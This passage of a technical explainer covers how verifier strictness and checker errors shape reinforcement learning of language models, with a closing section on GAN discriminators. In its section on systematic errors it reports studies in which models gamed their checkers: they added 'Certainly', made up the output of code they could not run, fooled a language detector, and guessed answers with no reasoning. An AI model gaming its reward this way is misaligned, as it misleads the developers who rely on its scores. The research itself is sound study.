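Patel, Lee and colleagues also tried penalizing failed episodes under the all-correct rule. The penalty changed the weights after every failure, so the student left the plateau sooner. But a penalty above a certain threshold created a second stable state with poor accuracy, and a student with random initial weights would most likely end up there. Penalties somewhat below the threshold slowed the final stage of learning, so only a narrow range was useful.

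This result doesn't carry over directly to GRPO. With pass/fail scores, GRPO's rescaling produces the same advantages whether a failure scores 0 or −5. The size of the penalty matters in GRPO only if an attempt has more than two possible outcomes, for example if the policy can abstain.

### The same trade-off in two video games

Patel and colleagues also tested the trade-off in games because the student's decisions there affect what it sees next, unlike in the perceptron model. The first game was Bossfight, in which the agent moves left or right to dodge projectiles from a boss. They changed the rules so that the agent couldn't defeat the boss and won only by surviving for 100 steps. They also put asteroids at both edges so that the agent couldn't hide in a corner. A very simple network chose the direction based on the pixels.

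Some agents trained with one life and others with four, so a four-life agent could take three hits and still earn the reward. The researchers then tested all of them with one life. Across ten runs of each kind, the four-life agents learned faster, but the one-life agents eventually overtook them. The one-life network also gave more weight to the parts of the image that help it dodge projectiles. The test used the rule the one-life agents had trained under, so it is weak evidence of which agents would have done better with four lives.

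The second game was Pong, where a deeper network had to keep returning the ball for 30, 50, 70 or 90 steps to earn a reward. Agents with longer requirements improved more slowly at first. Later, the 70-step agents began to improve faster than the 50-step agents, which began to improve faster than the 30-step agents. The 90-step agents never overtook the others, probably because they were still earning few rewards when training stopped.

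None of the Pong agents had reached their final accuracy by then because the researchers had run out of time and computing power, so the experiment is good evidence for the slow start but weaker evidence for the better finish. A longer requirement also means more play per episode. When the researchers counted game steps instead of episodes, the difference in speed grew and the difference in performance shrank.

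### Measurements in language models

Language models can show the same plateau. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. With reinforcement learning alone, its reward stayed near zero at first. Copies that had first learned from worked solutions improved sooner.

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of prompts produced zero advantage, and so gave GRPO no signal, in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a developer has to sample about 1.5 times as many prompts to fill a batch with useful ones.

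They also compared a basic version of GRPO with a stronger one at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of prompts with no correct attempt, and each version's test score as a fraction of the higher of the two scores. The correlation between the two measures was −0.86. This strong correlation doesn't show how much the missing gradients lowered the scores, because a model that is worse for any other reason will also fail more prompts completely.

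All-fail prompts don't go away quickly. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of prompts that earned no reward before and after one epoch of GRPO (one pass through the training prompts). They used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Problems | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
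| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Newer models would fail far fewer of these problems, but the table shows how much the training signal depends on the match between policy and prompts. The checker applies the same standard in every row, a correct final answer, yet about four in five of the harder prompts give no signal.

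A prompt on which every attempt fails can still move the policy a little. Many developers add a penalty, called the KL term, for drifting from a reference model, usually the model they started with. That penalty has a gradient even when every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* warns that on hard prompts this gradient can make the policy drift or even unlearn.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on only 190 problems, each of which it had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training mainly held the policy close to where it had started and did little to improve it.

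Training on problems that the policy very rarely solves can make it worse. In another experiment, the same researchers sorted training problems by the results of eight attempts, then trained three models on the different groups. Problems with mixed results gave the best average score for all three models, although the gain over the full training set was always less than one point. Training only on problems that the model had failed all eight times lowered the average score by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. With more attempts, the model would occasionally solve some of these problems.

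Part of the problem is that a lucky guess can be rewarded as strongly as sound reasoning. A lone success in a group of eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65 either way. In one run, the researchers trained a model repeatedly on a single hard geometry problem. The model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the checker accepted it. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens (word fragments) to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The responses shortened before accuracy fell, so a developer monitoring their length could have caught the problem early.

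Other problems seem hard only because the answer key is wrong. In one problem about how much a man spends on pills over 14 days, the correct answer is $574, but the key lists $41, the cost for a single day. The model answered $574, which the checker counts as a failure.

### What the model must already be able to do

Raising the pass mark can only lower a given policy's pass rate or leave it unchanged. Rad and colleagues showed that if the rate is zero, learning on the prompt never starts. The overseer may know exactly what a correct output looks like, but the policy can't learn that from a verdict of "fail" on every attempt.

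A language model normally gives every possible output some probability, so its chance of success is rarely exactly zero. In practice, a tiny chance is just as bad. If a model succeeds once in a billion attempts, a developer who samples groups of 64 will need about 16 million groups to see one success.

The pass rate falls exponentially with the number of steps in a task, so almost every attempt at a long task can fail. A policy that gets each step right with probability 0.9 completes a ten-step task 35% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, it completes the hundred-step task 37% of the time. A modest improvement in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) can therefore make a rule usable that was previously too strict.

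Recent theory makes this dependence more precise. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has to produce a correct sequence of tokens and learns only whether the whole sequence was right. A version of policy gradient reaches an expected error of ε in a number of iterations that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

1 / (α · γ² · ε)

Here α is the probability the base model assigns to the correct response, and γ is a margin that measures how clearly the right tokens are separated from the wrong ones. If α drops from 1% to 0.01%, this bound grows a hundredfold.

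The same paper proves that if the base model was pretrained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, policy gradient needs exponentially many scored attempts to get below the error rate that pretraining reached. It needs this many because only the final outcome is scored. If each step is scored, the number of scored attempts needed grows only linearly with the length of the response, though it still depends on how good the base model is.

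*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in terms of coverage, which is roughly how much probability the base model gives to good responses. It proves a lower bound on the number of gradient steps needed, and this bound grows as the initial coverage gets worse. Even when coverage is good at the start, conditions can still become unfavourable during training.

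Patel, Confavreux and colleagues found an even steeper dependence in a version of their perceptron that has to combine several skills to complete a task. The training time it needed to master the task fell exponentially with how well it had learned the individual skills beforehand.

The limit applies to each prompt separately, but language models carry what they learn from one prompt to another. A policy that fails a hard prompt every time may start to pass it after practising on easier ones, even though the hard prompt contributed no reward gradient. This may explain some of the decline in the *VeriGate* table. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* describes a related result from 2026 about tasks that combine many reasoning steps. Long tasks can make the policy gradient exponentially small, but training on a mixture of difficulties can let the model progress from easier tasks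 to harder ones.

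## Is it worse to reject good work or to accept bad work?

Real overseers also make mistakes. Many of them estimate how good an output is and accept it if the estimate is above a threshold, so raising the threshold usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, puts both errors into one number:

J = (share of good outputs accepted) − (share of bad outputs accepted)

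A perfect overseer has J = 1. An overseer that passes everything, fails everything or flips a coin has J = 0. If J is negative, bad outputs pass more often than good ones. Raising the threshold increases J only if it lowers the false acceptance rate by more percentage points than it raises the false rejection rate.

### How J enters the update

Rad and colleagues work out what J does to GRPO. They assume that errors are random, so that every good output has the same chance of rejection and every bad output has the same chance of acceptance. With scores of 1 and 0, a good output then scores J more than a bad one on average. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives

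average advantage of good outputs − average advantage of bad outputs = J / σ

Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the pass rate. If a share p of the attempts is good and the overseer accepts a share f of the bad ones, then q = f + J·p.

For the policy with two outputs, good and bad, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the policy moves towards good outputs. At zero it doesn't move on average, and below zero it unlearns what it could do. Rad and colleagues sum up the first case as "rate, not fate", because errors slow the training down but the policy ends up in the same place. As a rough guide, they expect training with J = 0.5 to take about twice as many steps as training with a perfect overseer.

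The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Software tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They used groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty, and ran every setting five times for two epochs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

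| J | False acceptances | False rejections | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about fate is much less certain, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. The claim also assumes there is no KL penalty. With that penalty, the same theory predicts that the policy settles somewhere between the reference model and perfection, and that a lower J leaves it further from perfection.

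### Comparing a strict and a lenient threshold

The two runs with J = 0.3 ended at different accuracies, so something besides J must affect accuracy. To see why, suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are good. With a strict threshold, the overseer accepts 50% of the good outputs and 1% of the bad ones, so J = 0.49. With a lenient threshold, it accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so J = 0.75.

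The strict threshold passes 5.9% of outputs and the lenient one passes 27.5%, so the strict threshold has a smaller σ. With very large groups, the gap J/σ is 0.49/0.236 = 2.08 for the strict threshold and 0.75/0.447 = 1.68 for the lenient one. The strict threshold does better despite its lower J because 85% of the outputs it passes are good, compared with 35% for the lenient threshold.

Real groups are small, and many of them contain no passing attempt. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores in one group, which is zero when they all agree. In any group, the average of score times advantage equals s. So a passing attempt has an average advantage of E[s]/q, and a failing one has −E[s]/(1 − q), where E[s] is the average of s over many groups. These differ by E[s]/(q(1 − q)). A good output is more likely to pass than a bad one by J, which gives

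gap = J · E[s] / (q(1 − q))

For very large groups, E[s] equals σ and the formula reduces to J/σ. For smaller ones, it gives:

| Attempts per group | Gap, strict | All-fail groups, strict | Gap, lenient | All-fail groups, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 61% | 1.49 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.56 | 38% | 1.61 | 0.6% |
| 32 | 1.84 | 14% | 1.65 | under 0.01% |
| Very large | 2.08 | 0% | 1.68 | 0% |

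With eight attempts per group, the lenient threshold gives the better signal, because under the strict threshold every attempt fails in most groups. The strict threshold becomes better somewhere between 16 and 32 attempts, but never with an algorithm that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With that algorithm, the gap is J in large groups and slightly less in small ones.

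Even in very large groups, the strict threshold gives a larger gap than the lenient one only when no more than about 20% of the attempts are good. A modest rate of false acceptance produces many undeserved passes when most attempts are bad, but false rejections do more damage than false acceptances when most are good.

This probably explains the two runs with J = 0.3. At the model's starting accuracy of 12.8%, the formula for groups of eight gives a gap of 0.75 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.60 when they are all false acceptances. At an accuracy of 87.2%, the two figures would swap. This calculation treats every problem as equally hard, which is a big simplification. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts a reversal. If the overseer never rejects good work, the policy's remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false rejections,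 it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. So their experiment shows that false acceptances do more harm when a model fails most of its problems, but the result may not hold for a model that solves nearly all of them.

### When the errors follow a pattern

The theory so far treats errors as random, but a real checker tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid outputs with that property, which changes the error rates, and therefore J, during training.

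They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one type of error at a time and still know the model's true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 problems and four attempts per problem, using a variant of GRPO. On new problems, the models then had these accuracies:

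| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
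| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right, so training with the last checker left both far worse than they had started. The theory of random errors can't explain this, because it predicts a collapse only when J is negative. A checker that never rejects a correct answer has J = 1 − f, which is never negative.

The effect of rewarding a word depends on the behaviour that comes with it. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise sensible solution. Once nearly every attempt passed, the scores no longer differed and learning stalled. Models rewarded for "python" began writing code they couldn't run and making up its output. They earned full marks for this and did it instead of the arithmetic.

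Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain a phrase and average the advantages those outputs would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase are better than average. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a checker that accepted any output containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

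| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs with the phrase at the start | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

A phrase that tends to appear with correct answers spreads along with them, and the model stops improving too early. A phrase that appears with wrong answers dies out if it is rare enough at the start, but it can take over if it is common. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its own instructions and never gave an answer.

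One comparison shows the risk of judging a checker by its error rate. The researchers took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and restricted it to one side, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checker was strictly harder to satisfy and made fewer false acceptances at the start, but it trained worse models, especially with OLMo, probably because it pushed them to be wrong in a consistent direction.

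False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Training started slowly but recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repetitive English words. Developers wouldn't want either habit, so the harm was somewhat more than a delay. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model has no way around it and learns nothing in that subject.

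The results for random errors are harder to interpret. Random rejections harmed OLMo more than random acceptances did, which fits the idea that false rejections do more harm once most answers are right. For Qwen, random acceptances did slightly more harm.

These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed. The main results held up with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model. They also depend heavily on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other models didn't harm it.

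### What a wider set of studies says

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect overseers published up to September 2026. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed (J = 0.2). With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed (J = 0.4). Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty, as there often is in practice.

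False acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and can do so even if they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger behave more like noise. When Zhu and Kang replaced 10% of the correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points. Replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

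False rejections remove training signal but don't reward anything wrong. Gupta and Joshi consider them the less harmful error, though they slow early learning and can lower the final score.

One result doesn't fit this account well. Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or a detail of the algorithm may have amplified a useful tendency the model already had. Either way, a rising score on an old benchmark isn't good evidence that the overseer works.

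The review also found conflicting advice for developers. Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good, while Rad and colleagues recommend J. In the example with two thresholds, the strict one had higher precision and the lenient one had a higher J. Which one trained better depended on the group size, so neither rule can be right in general.

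### How often do mathematics checkers reject correct answers?

Checkers for mathematics usually extract the model's final answer and compare it with a reference using hand-written rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. However, they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems called Skywork-OR1. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers.

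The false-rejection rate was higher for stronger models, partly because they solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. A checker can therefore become stricter in effect as the policy improves, even if its rules stay the same.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one widely used checker were correct. This is a share of the rejections, not of all correct answers. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

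Early in training, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on 50% of prompts. When language models re-marked the same attempts, the figure was 35%. So on about 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no credit.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a small language model that rechecks any answer the rules reject. Using it in training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from their own benchmark of hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three changed by about one point in either direction. The training questions were also chosen from those the rules were known to misjudge, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical dataset.

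Huang and colleagues trained a model with a similar combination. It averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, and training took about 26% longer. A more accurate checker doesn't always help this much. Gupta and Joshi mention one called xVerify that is far more accurate than the usual rules but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Adding a language model can also cause false acceptances, which a policy may learn to exploit.

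Many false rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning and collected 307,420 verdicts on them from four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to get it rejected. Two settings of the same software library disagreed about half of the time. These results show that a checker can be very strict about details unrelated to mathematics, but the percentages can't be read as error rates in training, because models produce these variants less often than Xin's test did.

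Xin also found a systematic false acceptance. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected all answers that were off by one when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Its false-acceptance rate on this test averaged 16%, which doesn't reflect its behavior in either range.

### Rigid format rules

Developers sometimes make a checker strict about format on purpose, for example by requiring the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training base models on mathematics. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. The other used the same scores but gave −1 to any response without the required format.

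Llama-3.1-8B was bad at following the format. Under the second reward, its responses quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but it also got worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter.

GRPO's advantage formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy makes four attempts, of which one is correct but unboxed, two are wrong and unboxed, and one is wrong but boxed. If each unboxed answer scores −1 and the boxed wrong answer scores 0, the boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the correct answer gets −0.58. Without the format rule, the correct answer would have got the +1.73.

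This may also be why Zeng and colleagues saw a collapse where Egashira and colleagues saw only a delay. In the arithmetic experiment, a correct answer in the wrong format scored 0, the same as a wrong answer. The right format alone earned nothing, so the policy could increase its reward only by getting both the format and the answer right. With a penalty of −1 for bad format, a wrong answer in a box scores higher than a correct answer without one, and a weak model will learn to use the box much more easily than it learns the mathematics.

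A model can learn a required format without a separate penalty for breaking it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training in which the checker scored only the text between two answer tags, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else. The developers wrote a prompt that got the base model to use the tags most of the time even before this training. Correct answers therefore appeared between the tags often enough to earn rewards from the start, and the model quickly learned to use the format consistently.

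## What do generative adversarial networks show about a judge that always wins?

An overseer that never makes a mistake (J = 1) can still give a poor training signal. The best-studied example is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014.

A GAN trains two neural networks together. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D sees real images as well as generated ones and gives each image x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. The original loss is

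L = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise L and G to lower it. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, derives the best possible discriminator for a given generator:

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

An image three times as likely to come from the real set as from the generator therefore scores 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, every image scores 0.5.

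With this discriminator, L equals 2·JS − 2 log 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to log 2 (about 0.69), when they don't overlap. In theory, developers should train the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update, because each update would then reduce the true difference. In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator got better.

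### Why a perfect discriminator gives no gradient

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why. They begin by showing that a perfect discriminator usually exists. A typical generator might turn 100 random numbers into an image of 4,096 pixels, so its outputs cover only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images also seem to lie close to a thin surface, since most combinations of pixels look like nothing at all. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over more than a negligible part of their area. Similarly, two curves on a sheet of paper may cross at a few points, but if they run together along a stretch, the slightest nudge will separate them. So some discriminator can give 1 to practically every real image and 0 to practically every generated one, even when the generated images look excellent.

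That discriminator's score is also flat around each generated image. Suppose the two surfaces are a distance δ apart. The discriminator can then give 0 to everything within δ/3 of a generated image, so a small change to the image leaves its score at 0. A GAN's training algorithm differentiates through the discriminator to work out how each pixel should change to raise the score, then adjusts the generator's parameters to match. If no small change raises the score, the parameters don't change.

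Actual discriminators are never quite perfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bound the gradient for a nearly perfect one. Let D differ from D* by less than ε, adding the error in the score to the error in its slope. For one generated image, the gradient of log(1 − D) is the slope of D times the sensitivity of the image to the generator's parameters, divided by 1 − D. The perfect discriminator has a score of 0 and a slope of 0 there. The slope of D must therefore be below ε, and 1 − D must be above 1 − ε. If the root-mean-square sensitivity is at most M, the size of the generator's gradient is below

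M · ε / (1 − ε)

This is 0.11M when ε is 0.1, and 0.001M when ε is 0.001.

To test the theory, they trained a DCGAN, a standard image generator of the time, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and it quickly became near-perfect even after the generator had trained for 25 epochs and was producing remarkably good images. As the discriminator trained, the generator's gradient shrank fast, in the best case by a factor of 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator steps. The experiment doesn't show how often a discriminator gets this far ahead in normal training, where the generator keeps changing and the discriminator gets only a few steps at a time.

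### The alternative loss

Goodfellow and colleagues already knew that the original loss could stall, and recommended that the generator minimize −log D(G(z)) instead. The two losses have the same aim but very different slopes. The discriminator network computes a raw number s, called the logit, and converts it to a score with D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to s:

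| Score of a generated image | Slope of log(1 − D) | Slope of −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

When the discriminator confidently rejects an image, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is almost zero under the original loss and at its steepest under the alternative. Either slope is then multiplied by the slope of the logit with respect to the image, so the alternative helps only if the logit changes with the image.

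Arjovsky and Bottou found that this loss replaces vanishing gradients with unstable ones. Its gradient divides the slope of D by D, and near a perfect discriminator both are tiny numbers made up mostly of error. They prove that if the errors are independent random noise, each coordinate of the update follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in the DCGAN experiment the gradients did grow larger and noisier as the new discriminator improved, except when the generator had already converged. Updates that used these gradients made the images noticeably worse.

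They also show that when the discriminator is optimal and the distributions do overlap, this loss heavily penalizes a generator for images that look fake but barely penalizes it for leaving out whole categories of real images. That fits a common failure called mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image.

### A critic whose score measures distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for any two distributions that don't overlap, whether they are close together or far apart. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. In Weng's example, four piles in a row contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and should contain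 1, 2, 4 and 3. This takes 5 units of work: moving two shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third and one from the fourth to the third.

Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line at position 0, and the generator's outputs lie on a parallel line at position θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, where it drops to zero. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so moving the generator's line from 1 to 0.5 halves this distance but leaves the divergence unchanged.

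To estimate this distance, Arjovsky and colleagues train a critic f, which can give an image any number as its score. The distance equals

W = max ( E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)] )

where the maximum is over all functions whose score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between images. For the parallel lines with θ above 0, the best critic is simply f = −(horizontal position). Real points score 0 and generated points score −θ. This critic separates the two lines perfectly, so it "wins" every time, yet a generated point's score rises steadily as it approaches the real line. More training only makes the critic's gradient more reliable, and Arjovsky and colleagues therefore recommend training it to its optimum. In their experiments, it got five updates for each update of the generator.

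*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which the paper called "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the critic's slope moves away from 1. The penalty uses 1 because an optimal critic has that slope along the lines that connect matched real and generated points.

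The original Wasserstein GAN worked better than a standard GAN in several tests on pictures of bedrooms. In one test, the generator lacked a component that usually stabilizes training, and the standard GAN failed to learn while the Wasserstein GAN still produced images. Arjovsky and colleagues saw no mode collapse in any Wasserstein run, although training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or an optimizer that used momentum.

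### Is the trouble the judge's strength or the shape of its score?

The Wasserstein results suggest that a strong judge does no harm if its score takes the right form. But there are good reasons to doubt the explanation based on distance.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) point out in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that the vanishing-gradient argument applies to the original loss, while most working GANs had already been using −log D. They ran the parallel-lines problem as an experiment, and a GAN with the −log D loss solved it. They also show that this loss keeps its gradient for two bell curves that are far apart, even with an optimal discriminator.

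If the real and generated data follow bell curves with means of 0 and 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the optimal logit is s = 50 − 10x, which has a slope of −10 everywhere. A typical generated point at x = 10 has a logit of −50, so its score is about 2 × 10⁻²². The gradient of the original loss at that point is about 2 × 10⁻²¹, but the gradient of −log D is 10, and it pushes the point towards the real data. The discriminator is the same in both cases and almost never makes a mistake; only the conversion of its logit into a loss differs.

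This calculation requires the bell curves to overlap, even if only slightly. When they don't, theory doesn't determine the slope of the logit, and what the generator learns depends on the values the discriminator network happens to output between the curves.

The discriminator's strength did matter somewhat in Fedus and colleagues' experiments. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradients with the alternative loss, but 100 updates gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. A gradient penalty made the GAN more robust to heavy discriminator training, though more updates still didn't always help. On three image datasets, GANs with the alternative loss and a gradient penalty performed about as well as a Wasserstein GAN and trained much faster, because they needed only one discriminator update per step. The Wasserstein GAN got worse with only one.

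So a technique that researchers had justified with the Wasserstein distance also worked without it. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) go further in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, arguing that practical critics don't estimate the distance well and that estimating it more accurately on small batches produces worse images. One reason is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel. On small batches, even a perfect generator, which outputs actual images from the dataset, has a larger average distance than one that outputs a few blurry averages. They credit the success of Wasserstein GANs to the restriction on the discriminator's slope, and perhaps to well-chosen settings. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) also warns that a critic can rarely be trained to its optimum, and that doing so would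 make it overfit the training images.

Some of the instability in GANs has little to do with the judge being too good. In another of Weng's examples, two equally strong players compete: one adjusts x to minimize xy, and the other adjusts y to minimize −xy. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both take gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or roughly 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

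Current practice mostly restricts the discriminator's slope instead of keeping the discriminator weak. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one, with penalties on the discriminator's slope for both. On a test set with 1,000 kinds of image, training diverged with the penalty only on real images, because the slope on generated images exploded. With both penalties, the GAN produced all 1,000 kinds, while a GAN with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693. The penalties act roughly like adding noise to both sets of images so that they overlap, a remedy Arjovsky and Bottou had suggested. They also flatten the discriminator once the generator matches the data, which keeps the discriminator from pushing the generator away again.

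Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, use an approximate version of these penalties, which punishes the discriminator if its score changes much when they add a little noise to an image. They also train the discriminator to match the features of a large pretrained vision model, which gives it more knowledge. Their GAN scored 2.18 on FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images where lower is better. A strong non-GAN model that also generates an image in one step scored 3.43, and the best models that take hundreds of steps per image scored 1.35.

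Not every adversarial method needs gradient penalties. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) applies them to both real and generated samples, but *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports that its method, which learns the path from noise to image in ever smaller steps, trains properly without them.

Holding the discriminator back has worked less well. Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) write in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* that giving the generator several updates for each discriminator update has limited benefits and often causes other instabilities. (Some GANs instead make the task and the discriminator harder in stages.) Most of the trouble in GANs therefore seems to come from the shape of the score, although a discriminator with 100 updates per step can still do harm.

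### What changes when the policy sees only a score

A GAN's generator receives far more information than a policy in reinforcement learning. The gradient through the discriminator gives a direction in which to change each pixel, even if the generator has produced only one image. A language model's overseer gives a whole answer a single score, and the algorithm can't move a word slightly towards a better one, so it has to compare the scores of several complete answers.

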